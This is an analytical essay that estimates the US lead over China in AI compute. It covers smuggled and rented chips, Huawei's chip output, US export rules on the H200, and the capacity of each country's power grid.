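The known cases are uncertain too. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia's auditors could find only about 86,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling any. If they are right, the documented total of smuggled chips falls by about two-fifths. Epoch AI's model allows for this possibility, and the calculation based on Chinese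 sellers doesn't depend on whether Megaspeed smuggled chips.

Other evidence suggests that smuggling is large and has grown. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records, trade data and company records to trace restricted chips to China through university purchases and Southeast Asia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports (Juniewicz, *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*).

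Nanos and colleagues find at least $11 billion of suspicious server trade in public statistics for 2026. The average price of the servers, $350,000 to $450,000, is far too high for ordinary machines. At the price per H100e of the diverted Supermicro servers ($2.5 billion for 141,000 H100e), $11 billion would buy about 620,000 H100e, nearly as much as Epoch AI's median estimate for the previous two years combined. Nanos and colleagues also say that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 0.7 to 1.2 million H100e per gigawatt, 1.5 GW is 1 to 1.8 million H100e. This fits well with a total of 1.28 million H100e, made up of 660,000 through 2025 and 620,000 since.

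### Compute that Chinese companies rent

Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting them from cloud providers in Malaysia, Japan or the United States. In May, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described such arrangements as legal under US law at the time, and reported that Tencent had agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200 chips through a Japanese provider. ByteDance planned to use 36,000 B200s in Malaysia, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator*. Together the two deals come to about 128,000 H100e.

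King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, tried to bound the amount Chinese companies rent. Her upper bound starts with the 20 million H100e sold worldwide from 2022 through 2025. Removing sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services leaves about 16 million. Removing the compute that cloud companies have set aside for leading American labs leaves 11 million, and a closer look at the smaller buyers lowers this to about 9 million. That is all the compute Chinese companies could conceivably rent, and they share it with the rest of the world. Her lower bound of 670,000 H100e comes from reported deals, and she thinks the true figure is probably near that.

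ChinaTalk simulated the likely size of known Chinese projects abroad, scaled up the total to account for undiscovered ones, and got a median of about 1 million H100e, with a range from 600,000 to 1.8 million. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that also gives 1 million for 2026. These estimates could easily miss large sites. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* describes a data centre in the Malaysian state of Johor with 584,000 H100e and an unknown chip owner. If Chinese companies use that site, ChinaTalk's lower bound could be almost twice as high. Everlyn and colleagues expect Chinese companies' overseas leases to double between 2026 and 2029 to nearly 4 GW, which implies almost 2 GW now. Their figure excludes chips rented from Western clouds.

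Chinese labs seem able to use rented chips abroad for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data over long distances, but once the data and code are at the site, most of the communication in a training run is between chips in the same cluster. The Chinese business magazine Caijing found many companies training abroad and running inference at home, according to 华尔街见闻's *中国公司使用东南亚算力风险正在抬升*. Rented compute may therefore matter more for Chinese model development than its share of the total suggests.

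The rental market is now under pressure from both the new US rule on remote access and Nvidia. Downing (2026) reported in November, in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, that Nvidia has told its overseas cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their use non-Chinese. Some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are reportedly trying to sell their chips. A direct count of who uses which chips would help, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) covers only American developers so far.

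### Reconciling the estimates

Adding the missing categories back one at a time removes most of the disagreement. The first four rows of the table are for the end of 2025 and combine ChinaTalk's counts of legal purchases, Chinese-made chips and rented compute with Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling. The US figure is 14.4 million H100e throughout, or 72% of the world's 20 million.

| What counts as Chinese | China's total | US lead | Published estimate it resembles |
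|---|---|---|---|
| Legally bought Nvidia and AMD chips, plus Huawei's | 1.2 million H100e | 12 to 1 | Epoch AI, by owner (just over 5%) |
| Also chips from other Chinese designers | 1.4 million H100e | 11 to 1 | None |
| Also smuggled chips | 2.0 million H100e | 7 to 1 | Epoch AI, by customs records (about 10%) |
| Also compute rented abroad | 3.1 million H100e | 5 to 1 | ChinaTalk (2.8 million H100e) |
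| Known clusters, early 2025 | 15% of the survey | 5 to 1 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Power capacity of all data centres, end of 2026 | Over 24 GW | 2.3 to 1 | Everlyn and colleagues |

The close match in the third row is partly luck, since the customs figure runs into 2026 and the smuggling estimate could be off by a factor of two. Using Epoch AI's full range for smuggling, the lead in that row could be between five to one and nearly nine to one. A second ChinaTalk article worked backwards from the compute that Chinese labs would need to train and serve their models and also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Its author admits to much guesswork and says both articles could be wrong in ways that cancel out.

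Bringing the ratio up to December 2026 takes a few more assumptions. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the world's stock has grown at the same rate, it is now about 50 million H100e, and the American share is about 36 million. For China there are two ways to do the sum:

- Applying the customs share of 10% gives 5 million H100e.
- Starting from 2.0 million at the end of 2025 and adding this year's chips gives about 3.5 million. The additions are roughly 600,000 H100e of smuggled chips, the 40,000 H200s that Grunewald estimates have entered legally, and perhaps 800,000 H100e from Huawei. (The Huawei figure is 4% of Nvidia's output, the most that Epoch AI expects, if Nvidia supplied two-thirds of the compute added worldwide.)

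The US lead in chips located within each country is then between seven and ten to one. Adding 1 to 2 million H100e of rented compute to China's total lowers it to between five and eight to one. A defensible range for the present lead is therefore between five and ten to one, and seven to one is a reasonable single figure. Higher ratios usually leave out smuggling and rental. For example, King cites a projection that Chinese companies will own less than 5% as much compute as American ones in 2026, which would be a lead of more than twenty to one.

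Beijing could change these numbers quickly by admitting chips waiting in Hong Kong. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) describes a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were there awaiting permission to enter the mainland. If the Chinese totals above include none of them, admitting them all would reduce the US lead in located chips from between 7:1 and 10:1 to between about 6:1 and 9:1.

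## Projecting the gap from chip supply and export rules

The United States now leads in chips located within each country by between seven and ten to one. Projecting that ratio means adding each year's new chips to both countries' stocks. For China the sum is:

New compute = (Chinese-made chips × H100e per chip) + legal imports + smuggled chips

China's domestic chip supply depends on how much its factories produce. Legal imports need permission from both Washington and Beijing. The amount smuggled, equivalent to roughly 600,000 H100s this year, depends on how many smugglers the authorities catch. A count of compute by user would also include what Chinese companies rent abroad.

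### How much compute Huawei can make

Huawei designs about 80% of China's domestic AI compute. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a forecast of Huawei's output, calculated from the memory available for each type of chip.

| Chip | Memory | Chips made in 2026 | H100e per chip | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, available in China | 750,000 | 0.5 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 0.77 | 330,000 |
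| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.5 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.5 | 40,000 |

The rows add up to 1.5 million Huawei chips and 870,000 H100e, close to Epoch AI's total of 880,000. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million chips this year, worth 23 million H100e. Huawei makes one chip for every four of Nvidia's, each with about a seventh of the computing speed, so its total is just under 4% of Nvidia's. At the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges most favorable to Huawei, the share is still only 6%. The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar result in December 2025, assuming that Huawei would make one to two million chips in 2026, with a combined compute of about 2% to 4% of Nvidia's.

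More than two-fifths of Huawei's 2026 compute depends on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM), much of it from a stockpile that Huawei cannot legally replace. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks of HBM in late 2024, just before US controls took effect. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share this year. After that, Huawei will depend on smugglers and Chinese memory makers, especially CXMT.

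Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM production from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. Huawei has to share this supply with other Chinese chip designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba. If Huawei uses only Chinese HBM, it could make around 1 million H100e in 2028, while Nvidia may make nearly 100 million, so Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's.

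The 1% figure excludes chips that use no HBM. In 2026 those chips give Huawei about three times as much compute as its chips with Chinese HBM, so Huawei could still exceed 1% without foreign memory if it kept making them. But they are less useful. A model first processes the prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then generates the answer, which takes fast memory. The 950PR, which has no HBM, suits only the first stage, and Huawei's published plans through 2029 don't include more chips of this kind.

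Smuggled memory could in theory raise Huawei's output much further. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers. This would cost more than $40 billion and bring Huawei's output to about 11% of Nvidia's, but Epoch AI calls smuggling on that scale implausible.

### Why more memory will not be enough

Epoch AI splits the gap between Nvidia's output and what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM into two factors, the amount of usable memory each company has and the compute it pairs with each gigabyte:

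- In 2026, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and 2.7 times as much compute per gigabyte, for a gap of about 200 to one.
- In 2028, it has 11 times as much HBM and 9 times as much compute per gigabyte, for a gap of about 100 to one.

Once the memory shortage eases, the main problem becomes the weak performance of each Huawei chip, which is due to manufacturing. SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, the tools that print circuits onto silicon with light. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the TSMC process for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC to keep roughly this twofold advantage through 2030, because China probably won't have its own advanced machines before then.

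Huawei could make its chips bigger instead, but a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. If 70% of the chips on a wafer work when each measures 137 square millimetres, the size of one Huawei phone chip, then only 12% of 800-square-millimetre chips would work at the same defect density. This probably explains why the Ascend 950 has a lower H100e score than the older 910C. The 910C joined two pieces of silicon of about 665 square millimetres each, many of which TSMC had made. For the 950, which depends much more on SMIC, Huawei reduced each piece to about 400 square millimetres.

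### Huawei's own plans

Huawei's published roadmap had performance doubling with each of the next two Ascend generations, ending with the Ascend 970 in late 2028. In September 2026, the company presented a faster roadmap with a sevenfold gain over two generations, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). If that gain applies to 4-bit speed, Huawei's chip would go from 2 to 14 quadrillion operations per second, compared with 13.5 quadrillion for Nvidia's B300, which is already on sale. Some of the gain would come from handling low-precision numbers better, which may do little for a chip's H100e score because that score uses 8-bit speed.

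Huawei also plans to stack layers of computing circuits, a technique it calls LogicFolding. This would fit more transistors into the same area without better lithography. Huawei is trying it first on phone chips, which are small and run cool, and the first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. Nvidia reportedly plans to stack its own, denser circuits in 2028.

Huawei is more competitive in large systems. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips, any two of which can exchange data at full speed. Huawei plans to link 8,192 in one system, although chips far apart in it have to share slower connections. The system's performance depends heavily on software, where Huawei is years behind. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. Chinese labs now have a strong reason to help fix such problems,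 so the software may improve faster than the chips.

Two of Epoch AI's other figures are more favorable to Huawei. Measured by memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models than for training them, Huawei's output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. If China's memory industry grows faster than most analysts expect, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030. Even after such a large increase, Huawei's output would be less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028.

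AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the Chinese government has restricted imports of Nvidia's H200 to pursue its target of self-reliance, even though Chinese companies are short of chips. Based on Epoch AI's figures, full self-reliance would substantially reduce China's chip supply for the rest of the decade.

### How the US rules on chip sales changed

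In October 2022 the United States barred sales to China of chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. The rule covered only chips that exceeded limits on both computing speed and the speed of links to other chips, so Nvidia could still sell the H800, which had slower links. In October 2023 the Commerce Department began restricting chips based on computing performance alone. This ended H800 sales to China, and Nvidia designed the much slower H20.

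In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped sales. That summer the administration agreed to grant licences in return for 15% of the revenue, but Beijing discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. The Council on Foreign Relations thought Beijing was probably holding out for better chips. That explanation looks weaker now, because Beijing has also kept out most of the H200s it could have had, and each H200 has more than six times the H20's computing performance.

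A January 2026 rule lets officials approve chip sales to China case by case, up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Applicants must certify that the exports will not delay orders from American customers or use factory capacity needed for those customers' chips. The government also collects a 25% tariff by having the chips pass through the United States on their way to China.

Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimates that the rule, which caps shipments to China at half the amount shipped to American customers, allows up to about a million chips, nearly all H200s. In March, the think tank estimated that a million would provide about four times as much compute as China could produce domestically this year. Epoch AI's later forecast implies that Chinese companies will make about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, including those made by Huawei's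 rivals, so a million H200s would roughly double China's new supply.

### What China has bought

Chinese companies reportedly ordered more than two million H200s, far more than both the rule's cap and the 700,000 Nvidia had in stock in January. Nvidia made another 250,000 by early March, then paused production while it waited for Beijing.

The US government was more willing than China's to allow H200 sales. Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees the Bureau of Industry and Security, pressed staff to speed up approvals, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026), in the trade publication DIGITIMES, reported that by July the United States had licensed more buyers but deliveries remained negligible. The first chips arrived in August under Chinese import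 licences. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. Ten companies had US approval, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, so their allowances would total about a million chips. By November, several of the big internet companies had each obtained around 10,000.

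On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said that the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to 25 October but was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason. At the reported price of $27,000 each, $2.4 billion would buy about 89,000 H200s, far fewer than the roughly 600,000 that Reuters reported in Hong Kong, which would cost about $16 billion. Nvidia may not yet have booked most of those chips as sales, or the Reuters figure may be too high.

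The government has meanwhile restricted other routes. The November rule on remote access requires a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the seller knows the data centre will provide a significant amount of compute to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Tencent's deal for 15,000 B200s in Japan is about fifty times the threshold. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

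The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. If it ended Chinese rentals entirely, the US lead, measured by who uses the compute, would rise from 5–8 to 1 to 7–10 to 1. The rule could also push some Chinese companies towards smuggled chips.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays until 10 January 2027 a rule that would extend controls on blacklisted companies to their affiliates.

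Congress has concentrated on newer chips. In July Senator Jim Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's annual defence bill (WBIW, *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA*, 2026). For at least 18 months, the act would ban sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200. It would still allow H200 sales case by case (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). Congressional leaders agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the final defence package, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December. The House could vote within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The administration doesn't currently allow Blackwell sales to China, so the act would mainly stop a president from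 allowing them.

### Whether each H200 costs the United States more than China gains

Before the January rule capped H200 sales, the Council on Foreign Relations estimated that buying three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could produce domestically in any year before 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Epoch AI's figures support this, since Huawei would still be making only about 1 million H100e in 2028 using Chinese memory. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the three million chips equally, each would get 750,000. A company that put its whole share on one site would have nearly three times the compute that xAI's Colossus had in late 2025.

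Three million is about three times what the January rule permits, so the scenario would require a looser rule as well as a change in Chinese government policy.

The Institute for Progress adds that the United States would lose compute too, because H200s and newer chips need the same scarce parts. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM3e memory and a B200 uses eight, so the memory in 100,000 H200s could go into 75,000 B200s. A B200 does more than twice as much computing as an H200, so for each unit of compute that China gains from a new H200, American customers lose about 1.7.

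This assumes that HBM3e supply is fixed whatever the price, and that all the memory would otherwise go into chips for American buyers. The Institute for Progress presents its figures as the maximum possible loss. If some of the memory came from extra production, the loss would shrink in proportion. The United States would lose more than China gained only if at least 59% of the memory (1 ÷ 1.7) would otherwise have gone into B200s for American buyers.

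The evidence for a severe shortage in 2026 is good. All three large HBM makers had sold their production for the year, and in March Nvidia moved factory capacity from H200s to its new Vera Rubin chips. But memory makers are adding capacity, so the 1.7 figure should become less accurate over time.

The argument is also much weaker for H200s that Nvidia has already made. Exporting those chips leaves American customers with less compute only if one of them would have bought the chips at the same price. Worldwide sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, which suggests that few buyers wanted more. But the typical price of renting an H200 rose from $3.20 an hour to $4.00 over 2025, so customers still had a use for the chips.

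Nvidia defends the sales as a matter of market share. Jensen Huang said in April that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). That doesn't address the point about memory, but Huang's comments on supply support the Institute for Progress. In March he forecast at least $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin sales through 2027 and said Nvidia would still be unable to meet demand.

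### The ratio with and without three million H200s

The table counts each H200 as one H100e and starts from today's estimated stocks of 36 million H100e in the United States and 3.5 to 5 million in China. Nvidia had at most 950,000 H200s in stock in March, so about two million of the three million would have to be newly made. The last row applies the full 1.7 loss to those two million.

| Scenario | US stock (million H100e) | China's stock (million H100e) | US lead |
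|---|---|---|---|
| No H200 sales | 36 | 3.5–5 | 7–10 to 1 |
| One million, all from existing inventory | 36 | 4.5–6 | 6–8 to 1 |
| Three million, no loss to US customers | 36 | 6.5–8 | 4.5–5.5 to 1 |
| Three million, two million of them displacing B200s | 32.6 | 6.5–8 | 4–5 to 1 |

The ratio falls mostly because of China's gain, and the lost B200s barely change it. However, three million H200s would narrow the absolute difference by 3 million H100e, and the lost B200s would narrow it by another 3.4 million. The Institute for Progress's argument therefore matters most to someone who wants a lead for the sake of wider deployment.

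In practice the sales would take time, and both stocks would grow in the meantime. Suppose that in 2027 the US stock grows 2.5-fold, to 90 million H100e, while Chinese companies make another 1.1 million, using new Chinese memory in place of the exhausted stockpile, and smugglers bring in 600,000. Without the sales, China would then have 5.2 to 6.7 million H100e, and the US lead would widen to between 13 and 17 to one. Selling China three million H200s would limit the lead to between 9 and 11 to one, with or without the lost B200s. Large sales would cancel most of a year's growth in the lead but would not make it much smaller than it is today.

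The 2027 projection is less reliable for the US than for China. It counts chips when suppliers deliver them and assumes that US companies can take another 54 million H100e in one year. Even at 2 million H100e per gigawatt, about the best Nvidia's newest systems can do, those chips would need 27 GW of new data-centre power.

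## Comparing the growth of the two power grids

The 27 GW of chips that American companies may add in 2027 would use 190 TWh a year if they ran at an average of 80% of full power. That is nearly twice what all the power plants completed in the United States in 2025 will generate annually. China's new chips would need two or three GW, and the power plants China completed in 2025 will generate about 1,000 TWh a year.

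Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds American data centres, said at Davos in January 2026 that very soon "we'll be producing more chips than we can turn on", except in China, according to Bloomberg's *China Ramps Up Energy Boom Flagged by Musk* (2026). Most people who argue this cite nameplate capacity, which greatly exaggerates how much electricity new plants will supply.

### What each country has built

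China's National Energy Administration (NEA), a government agency, and the China Electricity Council, the power industry's trade body, publish the main Chinese figures.

| China | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 to date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity used | 9,870 TWh | 10,368 TWh | 8,944 TWh (to October) |
| Installed capacity at end of period | 3.35 TW | 3.89 TW | 4.16 TW (October) |
| Capacity added | about 430 GW | 543 GW | 250 GW (to September) |
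| of which solar | 278 GW | 315 GW | 111 GW |
| of which wind | 80 GW | 119 GW | 59 GW |
| of which coal, gas, hydro, nuclear and other | about 70 GW | 109 GW | 80 GW |

The 2025 consumption figure comes from S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026), and the 2026 figure from the National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). PVTIME's *315GW+119GW* (2026) gives the solar and wind additions for 2025. For 2026, Yicai's *国家能源局：截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量41.6亿千瓦 同比增长10.9%* (2026) gives the total installed capacity, and Yicai's report on the Electricity Council's third-quarter review gives the additions. The National Bureau of Statistics (2026) reports a lower 2025 total, 9,716 TWh of generation, because it counts only the larger producers.

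China added the 543 GW in 2025, not in 2024 as some writers say. Xinhua's *Solar leads growth in China's power generation capacity* (2026) reports that capacity grew 16.1% in 2025 to 3.89 TW, a gain of about 540 GW from 3.35 TW at the start of the year. Xiao's *China shatters records with 142.6GW of PV from January to October* put the total at about 2.81 TW at the end of October 2023, so China took 14 months to add the previous 540 GW, of which about 430 GW came in 2024.

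China has added less generating capacity in 2026 than in 2025, when it had already added 398 GW by the end of October, according to CEEP, an energy research centre at the Beijing Institute of Technology. Solar accounts for most of the fall. China added 111 GW of solar in the first nine months of 2026, down from 240 GW in the same months of 2025, according to *China's solar installations fall 54% year on year despite September rebound* (2026). Many developers had hurried to finish projects before June 2025, when the government stopped guaranteeing prices for new wind and solar power.

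In July, the Electricity Council expected a strong recovery, forecasting 240 GW of additions in the second half of the year and 400 GW for the full year (Yicai, *China to Quicken Power Buildout in Second Half*, 2026). By October, it was forecasting only "over" 350 GW for the year (National Business Daily, *中电联：预计2026年全年新增发电装机有望超过3.5亿千瓦*, 2026).

The American figures are much smaller. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) counted about 49 GW of new large-scale capacity in 2024 and 53 GW in 2025, the most since 2002. In early 2026 developers told the agency they planned to add 86 GW during the year. The country's large power plants have about 1.3 TW of capacity and generated roughly 4,400 TWh in 2025.

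American generation has risen by less than a tenth since 2015, while Chinese consumption has roughly doubled.

The total in SEIA's *U.S. Adds 43 GW of New Solar Capacity in 2025* is not directly comparable with the EIA's 27 GW for large solar farms. SEIA, the American solar industry's trade association, includes rooftop panels and rates panels by their direct-current output, before the losses in converting it for the grid.

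### Why China builds faster

With demand doubling in ten years, Chinese planners could assume that a power station opened two years early would soon have customers. American demand was flat for roughly two decades, so a US company that built a plant early risked being unable to pay for it.

Ownership also affects how the grids grow. State-owned companies run most of China's large power plants and nearly all of its grid, and state banks lend to them at low interest rates. Private companies invested just over 145 billion yuan in Chinese energy in the first nine months of 2026, according to the National Energy Administration's October briefing. Grid companies invested more than 600 billion yuan, Xinhua reported from the same event. The government sets targets in five-year plans, and the grid companies can build long-distance lines to meet them.

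China also makes most of the equipment. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2022 that China had more than 80% of the world's capacity at every main stage of solar-panel manufacturing. A developer in Gansu buys panels from domestic factories that can make more than they can sell, while an American developer may have to pay tariffs on imported panels.

China has also had blackouts. In 2021 coal became so expensive that many power plants could not recover the price from their customers and cut output, and provinces rationed electricity to factories. In 2022 a drought cut hydropower in Sichuan. *Goldman Sees China Power Push Giving It Edge Over US* (Murtaugh, 2025) describes a surge since then in building coal and nuclear plants as well as renewables. China's nuclear capacity grew by 76% between 2016 and 2024, but this added only 24 GW (EIA, *China's nuclear power capacity nearly doubled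 since 2016*, 2026).

Opening a power plant in the United States can take years, which Bloomberg blames on heavier regulation and supply bottlenecks. President Trump's opposition to renewables has led to cancellations and further delays. Michael Davidson, who studies US and Chinese energy policy at UC San Diego, told Bloomberg that the federal government's approach amounted to "shooting ourselves in the foot".

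Building power plants ahead of demand leaves more of them idle. The average Chinese power plant ran for the equivalent of 3,119 full-power hours in 2025, 312 fewer than in 2024, and the figure fell by another 214 hours in the first ten months of 2026. Part of the fall comes from the growing share of solar, which runs for relatively few hours, but coal plants are also idle more often. Private investors would be reluctant to pay for so much idle equipment.

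China will probably add generating capacity more slowly for the rest of the decade than it did in 2025. Its plan for 2026–30 calls for at least 2.8 TW of wind and solar by 2030, which is 960 GW more than at the end of 2025. Another 100 GW a year of coal, gas, hydro and nuclear would bring the five-year total to about 1,500 GW, the figure people usually quote for the plan. BloombergNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm, projected more than 3.4 TW over five years, almost six times its figure for the United States. After adding only about 350 GW in the first year, China would have to add more than 750 GW in each of the other four to reach that. The BloombergNEF projection looks far too high, even though the government's targets are minimums and China has often beaten them.

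### From nameplate capacity to usable electricity

China added about ten times as much nameplate capacity as the United States in 2025. Wind and solar made up 80% of China's additions, so the ratio in electricity generated may be much lower.

China's solar and wind capacity factors can be calculated from official data. Xinhua's *China's newly installed wind, solar power capacity up 22 pct in 2025* (2026) reports that wind and solar made up 47.3% of the country's capacity at the end of 2025 but produced 22% of its electricity that year. Solar alone produced about 11.3%, according to figures in Global Times' *China’s installed solar power generating capacity surpasses coal power* (2026). That is 1,170 TWh, from panels whose total capacity averaged 1,040 GW over the year. Running at full power day and night, they would have produced 9,140 TWh, so their capacity factor was about 13%. The same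 calculation gives 22% for wind.

Both figures count only the electricity that plants supplied, so they already exclude curtailed power (wind or solar power that operators switch off because the grid has no use for it).

A capacity factor of 44% is reasonable for the remaining plants, most of which burn coal. China's coal fleet ran at roughly that level in the first nine months of 2026, when it supplied 49.1% of the country's electricity.

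The American figures below assume capacity factors of 24% for solar and a blended 45% for wind and gas. The solar figure is 24% because large US solar farms tend to be in sunny places and turn their panels to follow the sun.

| Added in 2025 | Nameplate | Capacity factor | Expected output per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| China: solar | 315 GW | 13% | 360 TWh |
| China: wind | 119 GW | 22% | 230 TWh |
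| China: coal, gas, hydro, nuclear, other | 109 GW | 44% | 420 TWh |
| **China: total** | **543 GW** | **21%** | **1,010 TWh** |
| US: solar | 27 GW | 24% | 57 TWh |
| US: wind and gas | 11 GW | 45% | 43 TWh |
| US: batteries | 15 GW | none | 0 |
| **US: total** | **53 GW** | **22%** | **100 TWh** |

China's 543 GW of new capacity, most of it solar, therefore produces about 115 GW on average. The ratio between the countries is still ten to one, because the US additions were mostly solar panels and batteries and have to be discounted too.

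Batteries count as zero here because they only store electricity that another plant has generated. They are still useful on a hot evening. The EIA includes them in its additions, while China's NEA leaves most of them out of its total. China had 167 GW of batteries and similar storage in September 2026, about 65 GW more than a year earlier. If the NEA counted them as the EIA does, China's annual additions would be more than a tenth higher.

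The correction also makes this year's fall in Chinese construction smaller. If the rest of 2026 has the same mix as the first nine months, 350 GW of additions will generate about 770 TWh a year. Nameplate additions would be 36% lower than in 2025, but their expected output would be only 24% lower, because wind and coal additions have held up much better than solar.

New plants also have to meet growing demand from other users. Chinese consumption rose by about 490 TWh in 2025, which leaves roughly 520 TWh of the 1,010 TWh that new Chinese plants can supply. American generation rose by a little over 100 TWh, about as much as new American plants can supply, which leaves little or nothing. Subtracting demand growth therefore increases China's relative advantage.

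China has used most of its surplus to burn less coal. Coal-fired generation fell year on year by 4.0% in July 2026, 4.6% in August and 1.9% in September, even though total electricity use reached record highs of 1,040 TWh in July and 1,030 TWh in August. A cool summer in eastern and central China also helped by limiting demand for air conditioning. The coal plants are still there and could generate more if data centres needed the power.

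### How much of China's capacity is spare

China's reserve margin is often put at 80–100%. American planners usually aim for about 15%, so a margin of 80% would let China connect almost any number of data centres without worrying about supply.

The Electricity Council expected demand in 2026 to peak at between 1.57 and 1.63 TW, according to Sxcoal's *China 2026 H2 power demand to rise 5-6% YoY* (2026). The table compares a peak of 1.6 TW with China's capacity at the end of September. The allowances in the last two rows are rough assumptions, with coal, gas and nuclear plants counted at 90% of their nameplate capacity, hydro and the remaining plants at 60%, wind and solar at 10%, and storage at 50%.

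| What counts | Capacity | Margin over the peak |
|---|---|---|
| All plants at nameplate | 4.13 TW | 158% |
| The same, without wind and solar | 2.12 TW | 33% |
| Also allowing for breakdowns, maintenance and low rivers | 1.75 TW | 9% |
| Adding back some wind, solar and storage | 2.03 TW | 27% |

A margin of 80% would require operators to count on 38% of all wind and solar capacity at peak demand, although the average over the year is about 16%. They might get 38% on a sunny afternoon, but not after sunset.

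The claim probably started as a figure from a few years ago for how far China's nameplate capacity exceeded its peak demand. In 2021 China had about 2.3 TW of capacity and a peak of about 1.2 TW, a margin of roughly 90%, yet provinces rationed power that year. On the same basis the United States has a margin of about two-thirds, with 1.3 TW of capacity and a record peak of 759 GW in July 2025. A large nameplate margin is therefore not proof that data centres have plenty of electricity.

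A dependable margin of 10–27% is also consistent with the Electricity Council's forecast that supply and demand will balance overall this winter, but that some areas could run short at peak times in a severe cold spell or if fuel is scarce. A country with an 80% dependable margin would have little reason to worry about shortages in cold weather.

Goldman Sachs makes a more careful claim, forecasting that China will have about 400 GW of spare capacity by 2030, three times what it expects all the world's data centres to need. The last row of the table shows 430 GW above the peak today, so the forecast is plausible if "spare" means all capacity above the peak. China could not promise all of that to new customers, because keeping a 15% reserve would take 240 GW of the 430 GW and leave about 190 GW.

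That smaller figure should hold until 2030 if China keeps adding capacity. Demand growth of 4–5% a year would raise the peak by 65–80 GW annually. Adding 100 GW of coal, gas, hydro and nuclear each year would cover this even without new batteries. The spare capacity could shrink quickly if the government cut back on coal plants to meet its climate targets.

Over a whole year, China's grid has far more power to spare. If its coal plants ran at 80% of capacity instead of 44%, they would generate another 4,000 TWh, more than 400 GW of data centres could use. Supply is tight only in the hours of highest demand, so data centres that could cut their use in those hours could draw on much more power. The same is true in the United States, which is why *Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris et al., Duke University, 2025) found room there for roughly 76 to 100 GW of flexible new demand.

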